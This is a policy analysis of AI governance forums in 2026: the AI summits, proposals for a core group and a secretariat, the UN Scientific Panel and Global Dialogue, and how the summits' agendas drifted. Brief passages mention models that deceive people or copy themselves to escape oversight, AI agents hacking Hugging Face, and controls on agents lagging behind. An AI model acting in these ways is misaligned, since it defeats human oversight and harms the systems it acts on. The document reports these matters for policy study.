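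*Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026) reports similar requests from the Swiss consultation, where participants repeatedly called for openness about how the host sets the agenda and selects participants for the summit. The organisers acknowledge that people who answer an open call are not a representative sample, but groups on several continents have now made much the same complaint.

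A secretariat would solve only some of these problems. It could keep an archive and publish a calendar, though a willing host could publish a calendar without a secretariat. A roadmap would give outsiders more time to prepare. But a secretariat would not by itself give them any influence, because a permanent staff could run a closed summit as efficiently as an open one. Governments would also have to agree on a rule about who may propose agenda items or comment on drafts.

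### Where the two proposals conflict

Both groups want governments to choose hosts earlier and follow up on commitments made at earlier summits, but they disagree about who should take part in the discussions. Velasco and colleagues would have a core group make decisions on advanced AI, with companies alongside it, and put the broader discussion in a separate track. Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. Their main complaint about the summits so far is the gap between the official track and everyone else, which the two-track plan could make permanent.

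The plan also brings companies closer to the decisions than it brings human rights groups. The practical reason is that companies build the systems and can promise to test them. But for Hickok and her co-authors, the lasting image of the New Delhi summit was the Indian prime minister holding hands with a row of mostly American technology executives. They would hardly welcome a rule that gave such companies a regular seat.

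The disagreement extends to what the summits should cover. Participants in the May workshop wanted them to prioritise present harms, such as biometric surveillance, the use of people's data without their consent, and the energy and water that data centres consume. A core track on the most capable systems would leave much of this to Track 2, which would receive less of governments' political effort.

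Observers disagreed about the size of the New Delhi summit. India opened the event to 300,000 people, and a senior official called this a deliberate effort to democratise it, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Chatham House complained in *Do AI summits work?* (2026) that membership had "bloated" and that the agenda was overcrowded.

The two positions may be easier to reconcile than they look, because outsiders' influence doesn't depend on how many governments decide. Sixteen governments that published their drafts and let civil society help write the agenda would be easier for outsiders to influence than ninety that negotiated in private. In her own essay, Velasco suggested giving governments, companies and civil society equal representation on planning committees and working groups, with governments making the final decisions. The later memo does not give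 civil society that role in Track 1. Restoring it would answer much of the objection about process, but not the objection that most of the world's governments would be missing.

### Who would choose the core group

Velasco and colleagues name sixteen likely members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these are the EU and its member states, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

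The proposed core group leaves out thirteen of the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, including Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes the Bletchley signatories as "Global-North dominated", and the proposed group would be more so.

The proposed criteria for membership include a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over the companies that build the most advanced systems, its concentration of experts and its regulation. They are joined by "and/or", which leaves unclear whether a country must meet all of them or only some. Requiring jurisdiction over the leading developers would limit the group to the United States, China and a few others. If a developing system of regulation were enough, Brazil and Kenya could ask to join, since participants in the May workshop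 named both as instructive examples.

Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, with which the authors want the summits to work closely. Spain and the Netherlands would be in the core group, although the authors do not list them among the network's national members. The authors mention geographical diversity earlier in the memo as a possible factor, but do not include it in their suggested criteria for Track 1.

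The proposal also does not specify who would apply the criteria the first time. In one of its models, the core countries would decide on new members, which works only once there is a core group. The timetable has the same problem, because the core group is supposed to choose the hosts, but governments would name the next three hosts within six months, before settling the rules on participation.

The hosting rules would also have excluded Switzerland. Under the proposal, host selection should favour neutral venues so that the major AI powers will come, but only core countries could bid, and Switzerland is not on the list. Regional rotation has a similar problem, because Africa, one of the regions mentioned, would have no eligible candidate when its turn came.

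Governments outside the core group might still accept it. Informal groups can meet without anyone's permission, as the G7 always has. India was not in the smaller session at Bletchley, but it later co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one. Velasco and colleagues add that countries with fewer resources already discuss wider AI questions in global institutions, and that clear criteria would show them how to join the group later.

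These points are reasonable if the core group keeps to matters that mainly concern its own members, such as how their companies should test new models, but weaker if it writes rules for everyone. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN agency ITU, estimates that more than 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance. Those countries could turn instead to the UN's Global Dialogue, which already has a joint secretariat, or to the new organisation in Shanghai.

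China might have doubts even as a member. Eleven of the fifteen countries in the proposed group are the United States and its treaty allies, so China could expect to lose a contested vote on where to meet.

Governments could make the group easier to accept by reserving seats for regions or by giving each host an automatic place. The paper's alternatives include a permanent core with guests invited by the host. But every extra seat makes agreement slower, and speed is the main reason for having a small group. The proposed staff would be useful whether sixteen governments took part or ninety, since two or three people could keep the records and remind each host of earlier promises.

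## The case for moving the work into the United Nations and other standing bodies

Supporters of the United Nations argue that it already has the subject, staff and membership that Velasco and colleagues want governments to give the summits, so governments would be duplicating an existing institution. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, call the UN "the only arena" where governments can deal with sovereignty, equity and safety together.

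UN bodies were working on AI before the first summit. UNESCO issued a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026) and later added a method governments can use to find gaps in their own institutions. Government experts meeting under a treaty on conventional weapons are discussing a ban on some autonomous weapons. Outside the UN, the OECD has a staff and a programme on AI. But none of these bodies gave every government a place to discuss AI as a whole, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly set out to provide one.

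### What the General Assembly created

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting. Governments had agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The table sets out the terms in the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

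| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts in a personal capacity, at most two of any nationality or affiliation, no UN employees | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Chairs | Two, whom the members elect: one from a developed country, one from a developing country | Two for each session, whom the President of the General Assembly appoints on the same principle |
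| Task | To assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | To discuss international cooperation and share experience |
| Output | One summary report a year, with thematic briefs as needed | A co-chairs' summary of each session |
| Meetings | Presents its report at the Dialogue; updates the General Assembly up to twice a year | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |

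The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can report that a safeguard fails, for instance, but cannot tell governments to require a better one. They must also disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their independence. The Panel was created by consensus, but the Assembly voted on its membership. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly appointed the first 40 members by 117 votes to two, for a term from February 2026 to February 2029.

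Governments gave the Dialogue a written scope, which the summits lack, but that scope is very wide. It covers safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in countries' capacity, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software and models. It also covers AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications. The only firm limit is that both bodies must exclude military AI. This mandate would do little for anyone who wants a fixed mandate to keep the agenda narrow. The co-chairs choose the main topics each year, much as a summit host does, and the co-chairs change every session.

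Neither body received new money from the UN's regular budget. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find staff support "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must publish. Two UN agencies, the ITU and UNESCO, coordinate a joint secretariat for the Dialogue, with help from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

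### The first session

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations came from 163 countries, and more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers. In closing, one of the co-chairs gave a higher figure of 4,200, which counts people who registered.

The discussion covered four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI; the divide between countries with and without the technology; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and oversight. The organisers had consulted on these for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN's opening statement as reported by IT-Online, a South African technology news site.

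Capacity-building means helping countries obtain the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. Governments have an obvious reason to want it, as more than 150 countries have none of the large computing hubs used for AI, according to ITU figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij. Experts at workshops described in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing Transregional Partnerships in Challenging Times* also argued that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build. People who send in submissions are not a representative sample, but if the ranking is roughly right, moving the summits' work to the UN would change its subject. A forum where every government has an equal say would probably spend more time on access and training, and less on testing the most capable models, than the core group that Velasco and colleagues propose.

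The Panel presented its preliminary report at the session, with a full one due in 2027. Its members said governments that wait for conclusive evidence about AI may miss the chance to respond. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable ways to control them lag behind. One of the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in the United Nations announcement (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The co-chairs nonetheless refused to recommend policies because they thought doing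 so would politicise the evidence.

The Panel has also shown one practical advantage of a body that exists between meetings. In September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the Panel published a brief that described the incident in detail, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. So governments had an account from a UN body when the Security Council met later that month to discuss the most advanced models.

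The Dialogue itself produced much less. On 8 September its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, issued an 18-page summary. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first two are that AI has great promise if governments weigh it against the risks, and that unequal access to infrastructure, data and skills still determines who benefits. The other two are that governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system, and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

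Few governments would object to any of this, but none has promised to act on it. The two co-chairs wrote the summary, and governments did not sign or endorse it. By that measure, the first Dialogue achieved less than the New Delhi summit, where 90 countries put their names to a text. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". In closing, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, passed on a challenge to return in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

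### How long the mandate lasts

In July 2026 Tanner and colleagues held a discussion among specialists, some of whom pointed out that the Panel has a three-year remit but the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. That meeting will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

The General Assembly's resolution convenes the Dialogue "annually" but sets the place and occasion only for 2026 and 2027. Governments may decide whether to continue the terms of reference of both the Dialogue and the Panel when they review the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The Panel is more secure than the Dialogue because its members' three-year terms run until February 2029, well after the review, but governments have not guaranteed the Panel's future either.

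The date of the review is unsettled. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) puts it in September 2027, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. Before then, the second pair of co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. This is harder than writing a summary, because governments have to agree on the result. The review could renew both bodies, or give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, as the Council on Foreign Relations suggests.

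A written mandate can therefore last only a short time. The AI summits have no mandate, yet their hosts have announced meetings in Geneva in June 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, both later than the last scheduled Dialogue. Unlike the summits, the Dialogue has a set occasion for governments to decide whether it should continue. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for it to continue. If governments let it lapse, they will have to do so in front of the countries that want to keep it, while a summit series can end because nobody offers to host.

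### Membership and legitimacy

The main argument for the UN is that every country belongs to it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the UN's advantage to its combination of universal membership and political legitimacy, which brings all countries together on formally equal terms. Camelli and de Mooij say that 118 countries are outside existing international AI initiatives, and argue that rules made in small groups would reflect the power of the few countries that have the technology.

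That count predates the New Delhi declaration, which 90 countries endorsed in February 2026. The UN has 193 members, so if endorsing a summit text counts as taking part, no more than about 103 can still be outside. The summits are reaching more countries, but signing a text that India had finished drafting is a weak form of participation, and a country that wasn't invited to a summit has no right to complain. At the Dialogue, it has a seat whether or not a host wants it there. The Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, recalled a delegate from a small country saying they had come "not to be a footnote".

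The consultations were also fairly open to people outside government. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. Governments also increasingly treat the UN as a natural place to discuss AI. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022.

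UN bodies can still be exclusive. The day after the Dialogue ended, the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society or universities, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. Civil society groups dislike the summits for much the same reason, so the legitimacy that the Dialogue and the Assembly gain from universal membership does not automatically extend to everything UN agencies organise.

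### Slow agreement

The Center on International Cooperation concedes that the UN's membership of 193 governments, the source of its legitimacy, is also its greatest difficulty, because so many governments tend to settle on the lowest common denominator. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly at the time, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among them was "almost impossible". She added of the UN as a whole that "we would never be able to build this again." Her remark is a reason to expect little from the Dialogue, but also a reason to keep using an institution that governments could not now replace.

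The UN process has been slow so far. Governments agreed in September 2024 to start the Dialogue, but it first met almost 22 months later. The summit series held its Paris and New Delhi meetings in the meantime.

Governments are far apart on human rights. The Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement to the Dialogue, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), in which international lawyers compared the statements for EJIL: Talk!, suggests that governments are more likely to agree on universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on that access. This goal fits the priority governments gave to capacity-building. It would give the second Dialogue something achievable to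 work on, but would leave the dangers of the most capable systems largely to other forums.

### The United States and the lack of binding results

The United States has taken a limited part. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to the Dialogue, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta treat this as an absence, which is a slight exaggeration, but Kratsios, who heads the office, had attended the New Delhi summit himself. In September he addressed only one UN body, the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Since the US government rejects global governance of AI under any name, moving the summits' work into the UN would probably mean continuing it with junior American officials, or none. That would seriously harm work on advanced AI, but do less harm to work on training and access, where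 other countries can do more by themselves.

Aneja and Gupta's larger complaint is that the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue". The UN lacks the authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms that governments discussed in Geneva. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, similarly considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

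This is a fair description of the Dialogue, but the summits' declarations are not binding either. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the effects of summit pledges "uneven and unclear at best". The Dialogue at least leads to a review in which governments could ask for it to do more. They may not, since the governments that resist binding rules at the summits will also take part in the review.

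Technical standards offer a way round the problem without a treaty. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie most AI products. Companies often follow such standards because doing so helps them sell abroad. But the people who write a benchmark largely decide what counts as safe. Chinese companies and institutions have been prominent in this work, and a state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's effort to turn the benchmarking standard into a working test system. American officials who distrust the Dialogue may come to distrust the ITU's standards work too.

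### How much staff there really is

The most practical argument for the UN is that it already has many staff working on AI, although its bodies mostly work separately. At the Dialogue, UN officials presented a survey of the system's own capacity-building work on AI. They had found 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, of which only 87, or about 14%, involved more than one body.

The Dialogue also relied heavily on people outside the secretariat. Tammsaar thanked members of his team for working on it for 249 days, and López said that two quite small missions had carried an enormous responsibility. Their teams had no duty to continue once the summary was published, and the new co-chairs have to rebuild much of the same knowledge. The joint secretariat should make this handover easier than one between summit hosts. South Korea also hosted the 2024 summit, so one of the new co-chairs comes from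 a government that knows both processes.

António Guterres's departure as UN Secretary-General may disrupt the organisation's work on AI, which he made a higher priority during his ten years in office. In Geneva he announced a child safety pledge, a Global Fund for AI, a network for capacity-building and an initiative on AI's environmental impact. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues see maintaining this momentum as a key task for his successor. The summits have a similar problem, since much of their early success may have depended on the British and French leaders. Under a less interested Secretary-General, permanent staff would maintain the UN's records and keep its meetings running, but they could not supply the same political effort.

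### The UN as coordinator

Many supporters of the UN want it to connect the summits with other forums rather than take them over. López told the closing session that the Dialogue's task was "not to replace these valuable efforts, but to connect them". A submission published by the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed meeting on internet policy, asks the Dialogue to link the AI summits with the OECD and other bodies without creating parallel structures. One of the specialists in Tanner and colleagues' discussion compared the UN to the conductor of an orchestra.

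Camelli and de Mooij have the most detailed plan. Over the first two Dialogues, governments would prepare a roadmap with six annexes, including a common framework for testing the most advanced models and a way to make national rules compatible. The last annex would map the existing bodies and compare three ways to coordinate them: a council, a mechanism between agencies, or an observatory. But governments would have to negotiate most of this in a forum that, as Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge, they designed for discussion and not negotiation. The consultations on common understandings are the closest thing to a chance to negotiate, and six annexes are a lot to cover there.

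The UN would need much less agreement to coordinate than to make rules. It could publish a calendar, record who has promised what and point out where forums duplicate work. The United States might tolerate this more easily than a negotiated roadmap. But the UN would have no authority over summit hosts, the G7 or the OECD, which would cooperate only if they found it useful. The 14% figure suggests that UN bodies do not always find it useful to cooperate with one another.

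Governments could test this fairly easily in 2027. The second Dialogue ends on 4 May, about seven weeks before the Geneva summit opens. If governments have agreed on common understandings by then, Switzerland could invite the Dialogue's co-chairs to present them and ask the summit's participants which ones they will act on. The results could go to the review of the Global Digital Compact a few months later. Switzerland is not obliged to do this, however, and after June the UN would have nobody to deal with on the summits' side unless the Emirati hosts took on the job at once. Even the modest version would therefore work better with the small permanent staff that Velasco and colleagues want.

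## Has the agenda drifted, and is the missing mandate the cause

Much of the case for giving the summits a permanent staff, or for moving their work to the UN, rests on the claim that they began with one subject, the dangers of the most capable AI systems, and lost it because no mandate required the hosts to keep to it. The declarations leave little doubt that the subject changed. The change counts as drift if the participants never decided on it together. Its cause is harder to establish, because the host, the guest list and several governments' politics changed at the same time.

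### Four declarations compared

| Text | Problem | What governments undertook | Link to earlier summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Serious or catastrophic harm from frontier AI, through misuse or loss of control | To build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, adopt risk-based policies at home and support a research network | First in the series; looks forward to meeting again in 2024 |
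| Seoul, 2024 | The same risks, plus barriers to innovation and unequal access | To support safety institutes and link them, work on thresholds for severe risk, and widen access to AI resources and education | Builds on Bletchley by name; looks forward to France |
| Paris, 2025 | Digital divides, concentrated markets, effects on jobs and the environment | To support public-interest AI, share knowledge about energy and work, and help start the UN's new AI bodies | Commends Bletchley and Seoul and notes the voluntary commitments made there |
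| New Delhi, 2026 | Unequal access to AI and its benefits | Very little beyond taking note of voluntary platforms, principles and playbooks | None |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments mentioned fairness, privacy, bias and the digital divide as well as catastrophic risks, and welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own capacity. But in the text the UK government published, the only sentence about future AI Safety Summits concerns the risks of frontier AI. The signatories pointed to existing forums and other initiatives for the broader problems. This is the closest governments have come to writing down a scope for the summits, and no later declaration repeats it.

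In Seoul, governments added subjects to the agenda without removing any. The ministers' statement, which the Australian Department of Industry reprints, has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The balance reversed in Paris. The signatories there praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only further safety work they promised was on information integrity and transparency, according to the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website.

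The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration and once in the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". Word counts are a crude measure, and the New Delhi text has a section on secure and trusted AI, where governments recognised industry-led voluntary measures and noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the copy of the declaration from the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

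A different set of governments does not explain the change. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text; Nigeria and Türkiye did not. Those 26 governments had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and, a little over two years later, endorsed a declaration that did not mention risk.

In 2025 the ITU described the summits as moving from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process. They do recur, but by the New Delhi summit the host's text no longer mentioned the earlier ones.

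### The International AI Safety Report

One product of the Bletchley summit, a report summarising research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, has kept the same subject and staff. The countries present agreed to support the report on the summit's second day. Britain, as host, commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it and promised to set up a secretariat, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023).

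Three months later the report had a set of written rules, which the summits still lack. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the chair the final decision on scope, authors and wording. The UN and each country represented at Bletchley could nominate one member each to an advisory panel, which had to meet at least twice for each report. A member who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have the disagreement recorded in a footnote or appendix. The rules covered only the first report and left the secretariat to explore what should happen after 2024.

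An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit. The full report followed in January 2025, slightly later than planned, and its authors presented it in Paris. By then Britain had agreed with the other participating countries to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

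The temporary arrangement was still in place a year later. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Every country that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including China, nominated someone to the advisory panel for this second edition, except the United States. Bengio said the United States commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The report has continued despite losing its most important participant, a change of government in Britain and three changes of summit host.

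The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN's Scientific Panel. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. The report therefore moved closer to the subject of the Bletchley summit while later summits were moving away from it.

This is good evidence that a staff and a written scope can keep work going, but not that they can keep it on a summit's agenda. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report, even though India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords to the 2026 edition. The report still depends on the British government, which can stop providing the staff at any time.

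### The safety institutes and their new names

The Bletchley signatories resolved to support an inclusive network for research on frontier AI safety. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU gave this a more definite form, a network of AI safety institutes. They expected the institutes to share research and information about models, monitor incidents and perhaps create joint tests.

By January 2025 the network had ten founding members, according to GovAI. Germany and Italy signed the statement of intent in Seoul but did not become founding members, while Kenya joined without having signed it. China was not a member.

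The network did not need a summit host to run it. Its members are public bodies with their own staff, and the United States chaired it at the time of the Paris summit. The founding governments had therefore given it continuity in a different way from the safety report, by dividing the work among national institutions that would exist whether or not anyone held another summit.

National institutions follow national politics. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That December, the institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names don't necessarily mean new work, since testing models for dangerous abilities fits any of them. Still, the institutes'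 own governments chose to stop using the word "safety" without any summit host making them do so.

Neither of the last two declarations refers to the network. In New Delhi, governments recognised a new Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can use. Ministers in Seoul had planned for the safety institutes to share test data and good practice less than two years earlier. The two projects may well complement each other, but nobody reading the New Delhi text would learn that the earlier one existed. (The declaration also welcomes an International Network of AI for Science Institutions. In spite of its name, this has nothing to do with safety testing and aims to spread the use of AI in research.)

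### The missing thresholds

The Seoul ministers also planned to determine when a frontier model would pose a severe risk without precautions, but nobody seems to have carried the plan forward. They were concerned about models that could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Governments were to define the relevant capabilities with companies, researchers and civil society, and hoped to have proposals to consider before the Paris summit.

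The UK government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. Twenty-seven countries and the EU took part. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

The Paris statement contains no proposals on thresholds and does not explain what happened to the plan. The ministers had not put anyone in charge of it, named a lead country or assigned it any money. Specialists may have stopped paying attention to it even before Paris. When GovAI listed the initiatives on which the summit most needed to report progress, it named companies' safety frameworks, the safety report and the network of institutes, but not the governments' own work on thresholds.

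Opposition to thresholds among the hosts does not easily explain this. France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates all endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul, so the hosts of every summit since then, and of the next two, had promised to work on thresholds. In his foreword to the 2026 safety report, Vaishnaw described "dangerous capability thresholds" as a practical way to reduce serious failures, but the declaration from the summit he helped to host that month did not include them.

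A small secretariat could at least have shown the French organisers the plan and asked what they intended to do. The plan might still have been dropped, because a threshold implies that a government should act once a model crosses it, which makes thresholds much harder to agree on than a summary of research. Although the safety report had staff and survived while the threshold plan had none and disappeared, the report also required far less of governments, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to staff.

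### What became of the Paris initiatives

The Paris initiatives, which were about development, energy and work, have not fared much better in the declarations than the safety projects. A political turn against safety therefore does not seem enough to explain what happened.

The largest was the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which was meant to support shared digital resources and help countries obtain data, computing power, skills and finance. The Paris statement attributes it to "founding members" without naming them, and gives no budget or staffing figures. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

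India co-chaired the Paris summit, and all three subjects were on the agenda of its own summit a year later. The New Delhi declaration has sections on access to AI resources, energy efficiency and skills, but it doesn't mention any of the Paris projects. Instead, governments took note of a new charter on spreading access to AI, a new collection of successful uses, new principles for retraining workers and new guidance on efficient infrastructure.

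The Paris projects may have continued without being mentioned at the summits. The energy observatory seems to have the best prospects, since the International Energy Agency is a permanent organisation with its own staff. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, counts philanthropic pledges among the practical results of Paris, and such funding does not depend on the next host. But the summits gave the projects' founders no occasion to report on their progress.

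The New Delhi projects have not yet been through a change of host. In April 2026, Hickok and colleagues found that many of them were still at an early stage and that there was no arrangement for tracking them from one summit to the next. Governments had only taken note of most of the projects, which does not commit anyone to fund them.

### How much the hosts decided

France had broadened the summit while President Biden was still in office. This timing counts against a purely political explanation, though France is often said to have turned the series towards innovation in response to a new mood in Washington. The leaders and ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", almost six months before the American election. The French working group on governance also began before the election.

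The leaders in Seoul used the new name in their own declaration, but they may not have realised how much would change with it. In January 2025, GovAI still regarded safety as a core part of the Paris summit, although it warned that a broader programme might dilute the focus on safety. The change the following month was more drastic, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an essay by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British security think tank RUSI. Participants hurriedly booked hotels around the city for sessions on security threats and companies' safety plans, and discussion of the new safety report was confined to a back room.

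Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others in AI safety had expected France to respect the process begun at Bletchley even if its priorities shifted. France had no obligation to do so. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, a much better domestic result than a paper on thresholds would have been.

The way the New Delhi summit treated the Paris projects is stronger evidence that the host controls the agenda. India cared about access and skills and, as co-chair, had helped prepare the Paris work on them, so it had no obvious political reason to pass over that work. The simplest explanation is that a host gets more credit for launching its own platform than for reporting on someone else's.

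Hosts also gain from a long list of signatories, and countries are easier to sign up when a declaration commits them to almost nothing. As the New Delhi summit ended, Vaishnaw told reporters that there was already consensus on the text and that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries behind it, according to Common Dreams, an American news site. He hoped for more than 80, and about 90 signed.

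### What the refusals in Paris explain

The United States and Britain both declined to endorse the Paris statement, but apparently for opposite reasons.

A draft of the statement leaked before the summit ended. According to RUSI, The Times then reported that Washington had insisted the text not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final statement kept its references to the UN and sustainability. On the second day, Vice President JD Vance told the summit "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Many observers suspected that language on diversity and inclusion also contributed to the American refusal to sign.

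The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Britain may also have preferred not to be separated from the United States. But if its stated reasons were the real ones, it refused to sign because the summit had moved too far from the subject Britain had chosen for Bletchley. The refusal would then be a result of the changed agenda, not its cause.

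Four other Bletchley signatories are missing from the Canadian list of countries that signed the Paris statement: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. RUSI says several Bletchley participants refused to sign, but a country may also be missing because its government was slow to reply.

American objections seem to have shaped the New Delhi declaration. It does not mention existential risk or the United Nations, it does not use the words "inclusive" or "diversity", and it treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy efficiency. DFRLab found it striking that the text did not mention the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, which were about to begin their work. Each of these omissions matches something Washington had reportedly objected to in Paris, and this time the United States signed. Nobody has published a record of the negotiations, so this close match may be partly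 coincidence.

A secretariat could not have changed this. Its staff could have told the new American officials what their predecessors had agreed in Seoul, but the officials could still have rejected it. A binding scope might even have driven the United States out of the summits.

### Widening the agenda and dropping parts of it

People who welcome the change object to calling it drift. The first summit reflected the worries of the rich countries where companies build frontier AI. Many governments that came later were more concerned about whether their citizens would have access to the technology, and they were entitled to raise this. DFRLab calls India's emphasis on health, farming and education "a useful corrective" to a debate about existential risk and corporate rivalry. Hickok and colleagues also credit the recent summits with bringing equity and sovereignty into the discussion, although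 they criticize how India ran its summit.

The declarations partly support this view. Leaders in Seoul agreed that safety, innovation and inclusivity were connected goals, and 58 countries signed the priorities in Paris, so both groups knowingly added to the agenda. Only ten leaders and the EU made the Seoul agreement, which is a small group to change the purpose of a meeting that 28 countries had started, but ministers from 27 countries adopted the same three goals the next day.

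However, governments can add subjects without abandoning earlier ones. In Seoul, they discussed chemical weapons and digital literacy in the same statement. Nobody proposed to the signatories that work on thresholds should end or that the summits should stop receiving news of the safety institutes, and no declaration records such a decision. The dropping of earlier work fits the definition of drift because it had no collective approval, while the widening of the agenda had at least some.

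Ó hÉigeartaigh would not have tried to reverse the drift. Shortly after the Paris summit, he argued that putting extreme risks, economic growth and social harms on one agenda in India would confuse separate problems and produce weak results on each. He wanted safety work to continue through its own channels, with the most advanced countries and their technical experts. The safety report and the network of institutes have continued in roughly this way. Thresholds had no such channel, so once they were separated from the summits, governments had no obvious place to discuss them jointly.

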